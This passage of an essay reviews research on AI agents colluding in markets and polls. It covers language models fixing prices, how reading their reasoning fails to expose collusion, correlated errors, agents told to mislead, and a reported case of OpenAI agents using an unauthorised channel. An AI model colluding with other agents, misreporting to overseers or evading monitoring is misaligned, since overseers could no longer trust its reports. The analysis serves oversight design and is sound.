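*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies a setting closer to a prediction market, in which traders have private information about an asset's value. The simulated traders were reinforcement-learning algorithms, not language models. They learned two ways to make more profit than competition should have allowed, without any agreement, communication or intent.

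One form of collusion relies on the threat of punishment. Informed traders make more money in total if each trades cautiously, because heavy trading quickly reveals their information. If the price moves more than cautious trading would explain, the algorithms respond by trading aggressively, which punishes any algorithm that traded too heavily. Dou and colleagues find this pattern when there is little random trading to hide such an algorithm and many of the other investors pay little attention to information.

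Under other conditions, the algorithms reach a similar outcome through a shared bias in how they learn. An algorithm that trades aggressively and loses money may drop that strategy for good, and so never collect the results that would show the loss was bad luck. If all the algorithms learn this way, they all become cautious. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues warn that this can make prices less informative, which is the effect an overseer would care about most.

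Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it requires intent. The objection is fair for the learning bias, which is closer to a shared mistake than to a conspiracy. It is weaker for the threats, since each algorithm's restraint depends on how the others would react. The two also call for different remedies, because hiding trades from the other traders would weaken the threats but would not affect a bias that every algorithm has.

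This kind of restraint would be less rewarding in an LMSR market where all the traders are informed, because together they would earn less if they were still holding back when the market closed. In Dou and colleagues' simulated market, by contrast, informed traders can profit at the expense of other investors.

### Does the written reasoning reveal it?

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether an overseer could catch colluding models by reading what they write before they act. Nine models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, each playing against one or two copies of itself. Lee and Park scored collusion by profit, with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for the most the sellers could earn together.

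| Model | Score with two sellers | Score with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Of the six smaller open models, only Mistral 7B scored above zero. The others undercut one another so much that they earned less than the competitive profit.

Lee and Park then compared the models' reasoning with their behaviour in two ways. They first checked whether the factors that a model said influenced its prices were the ones that statistically predicted them. GPT-5 did best on this test but still kept its profits above the competitive level. They also checked whether a model's talk of cooperating or undercutting matched its prices. The Claude models did best on this second test, because they wrote that they were cooperating and then did so. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, did poorly on the first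 test. An overseer therefore couldn't identify the colluders by looking for mismatches between models' reasoning and their actions.

Lee and Park conclude that regulators cannot rely only on reading the models' reasoning and still need to examine prices. But a regulator who read the Claude models' reasoning would have found the cooperation stated openly. The measures are rough because the researchers classified intentions by keywords, and because the scores for three sellers come from only six runs per model, which varied widely for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

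### From fixing prices to misreporting

A model that readily fixes prices might still refuse to report a probability it doesn't believe, because setting a high price doesn't require a false statement. Sellers who collude take money from buyers, whereas inspectors who misreport together must gain from the overseer's payments or from an outside stake. An audit of the software would also lower the scores of inspectors who had lied about it, but no audit reveals the correct price of a batch of metal.

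The ability to coordinate does carry over. Models told only to make a profit kept prices up by watching one another over many rounds, sometimes without exchanging messages. Inspectors that trade at a public price on many programs in succession have the same opportunity. They have much less to watch in a sealed poll, provided the overseer can keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research on how OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments communicated through an unauthorised channel in July 2026.

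Evidence from real markets is scarce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on language models as traders and found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

### Ten agents worth 1.4

Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The copies traded in an LMSR market on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

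The researchers calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of agents. A correlation of 0 would mean that one agent's mistake gave no clue to whether the other was also wrong, and a correlation of 1 would mean that both were always wrong on the same questions. For honest copies, it was 0.70. If *N* agents have an average error correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging those of

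*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. The markets behaved accordingly. Those with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The formula describes averages, not LMSR prices, so Begin and colleagues treat it as an approximation.

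They trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. In Tulu 3, another open model, the correlation rose after this step from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The increase makes sense because the training pushes every copy towards the same favoured answers.

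But preference training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so an overseer would not want to undo it. Copies that always gave the model's best answer would have perfectly correlated errors, but each would be as accurate as the model could be. Making the answers more random lowers both the correlation and the accuracy. At the most random setting that the researchers tried for Llama, the correlation fell to 0.21 and ten copies counted as 3.4 independent agents, but each copy's accuracy fell to 62%. The correlation is a good reason not to count the copies as independent, but it doesn't justify making each copy less accurate.

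Mixing models from different developers helped more. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones. An overseer's three inspectors would be worth about 1.3 independent ones if they were copies of one model, and about 1.7 if they were different models. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, also lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

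These benefits may shrink as models improve. Kim and others surveyed more than 350 language models and found that more capable models had more strongly correlated errors (cited by Begin and colleagues).

### Telling a shared mistake from a joint lie

A high error correlation is not evidence of collusion. In some of their markets, Begin and colleagues instructed certain agents to bet against the truth. These agents' errors had a correlation of only 0.34, half that of the honest copies' errors.

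A better test is to vary what the agents have to gain. If the three inspectors make the same errors on old programs whose release has already been decided, they probably share a blind spot. If their errors match only when their reports could affect a release, and all favour release, collusion is more likely. This test works only if the agents can't tell which programs are tests.

No scoring rule can remove an honest shared mistake, so correlated errors harm both markets and polls. An overseer can do more about them in a poll, because it can use the agents' separate records to find which agents tend to be wrong together, and then count those agents as one. A market price has already merged the agents' views, although an LMSR market at least doesn't pay in full for each repeated answer. Correlated errors do the most harm in peer prediction, which has no audit to expose them.

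A visible price might also spread one model's mistake to others, but the evidence is mixed. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study they cover, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

### When most of the agents mislead

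Begin and colleagues also compared the LMSR market with a debate, in which agents exchange arguments and revise their answers. Both used ten Llama agents, and the researchers varied how many were told to mislead. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Honest agents | Misleading agents | LMSR market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
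| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, and less accurate when most were misleading. Only the market's lead with nine misleading agents is clearly larger than chance would explain. Even then, the market was much less accurate than one honest agent working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

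Begin and colleagues attribute the reversal to how quickly misleading arguments spread in a debate. The market's budgets probably mattered too. Each trader started with $100 and carried its gains and losses through 50 questions, so a trader that kept betting on wrong answers lost influence. For this to work, someone has to settle each question before the next one. A poll that weights agents by their past scores could use the same information, so the result doesn't show that markets resist a lying majority better than polls do.

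In a further test, the researchers told the misleading agents not to trade when the market was already confident. With one honest agent among ten, accuracy rose from 58% to 75%. Begin and colleagues take this as a sign that the cost of overturning a confident price deters manipulators. But the agents had been told to hold back, and an agent with a large outside stake would have no reason to follow such a rule.

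The agents in these tests were small models answering questions with two possible answers. Many of the questions were chosen to trip models up, which may inflate the correlations. The misleading agents lied because the researchers told them to, so the results measure how much damage lies do to each method. They don't show whether models would choose to lie, or how much more harm a group of capable models could do by planning together.

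### Would different models still collude?

Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that an overseer can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. He says collusion is easiest when the agents are few and similar, communicate freely, and can watch one another over repeated decisions. It also helps if they all know these conditions hold, and if their plan still works when some of them drop out. An overseer can reverse most of these conditions by using many different systems, limiting their communication, asking each for a single decision, and rewarding some for finding fault with the others. Drexler adds that overseers have reason to do this anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

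By these criteria, sealed reports from many different models are close to the best arrangement, and three copies of one model trading repeatedly at a public price are close to the worst.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences between agents affect collusion. The sellers were versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that competed on price and could not send messages. The researchers made a seller patient or impatient by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising its profit.

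| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient seller and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in goals, information and type of algorithm all weakened collusion, as Drexler's argument suggests. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. An overseer that uses a smaller version of a model to check it may therefore get little protection. Adding a third seller did not weaken collusion either, but it had largely broken down with five.

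The main reply to Drexler is that copies of one model may keep up the same lie without agreeing to, because whatever one copy decides, the others are likely to decide too. An overseer can count all copies of a model as one source and use different models to check it.

*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* gives one reason that different models might become more alike as they improve. Although poor reasoners make different mistakes, good reasoners should converge on the best course of action for a given situation and set of goals. Very capable models from different developers might then predict one another's choices well enough to coordinate as copies of the same model do. The essay presents this as an extreme case that its wider argument doesn't need.

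Agents that reason alike can still have different goals. An inspector rewarded for exposing faults has a different best action from one whose goal is to get the software released. Opposed rewards protect the overseer only while they matter more to the agents than anything the agents could gain by working together. The pricing experiments don't test this, because their sellers had no goal beyond profit.

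Agents that collude by watching for defectors and punishing them do more harm in a market with a public price than in a sealed poll. Copies of a model that coordinate by reasoning alike don't need to see a price, so sealing their reports won't stop them, but scoring each report separately still penalizes their lie more than a market would.
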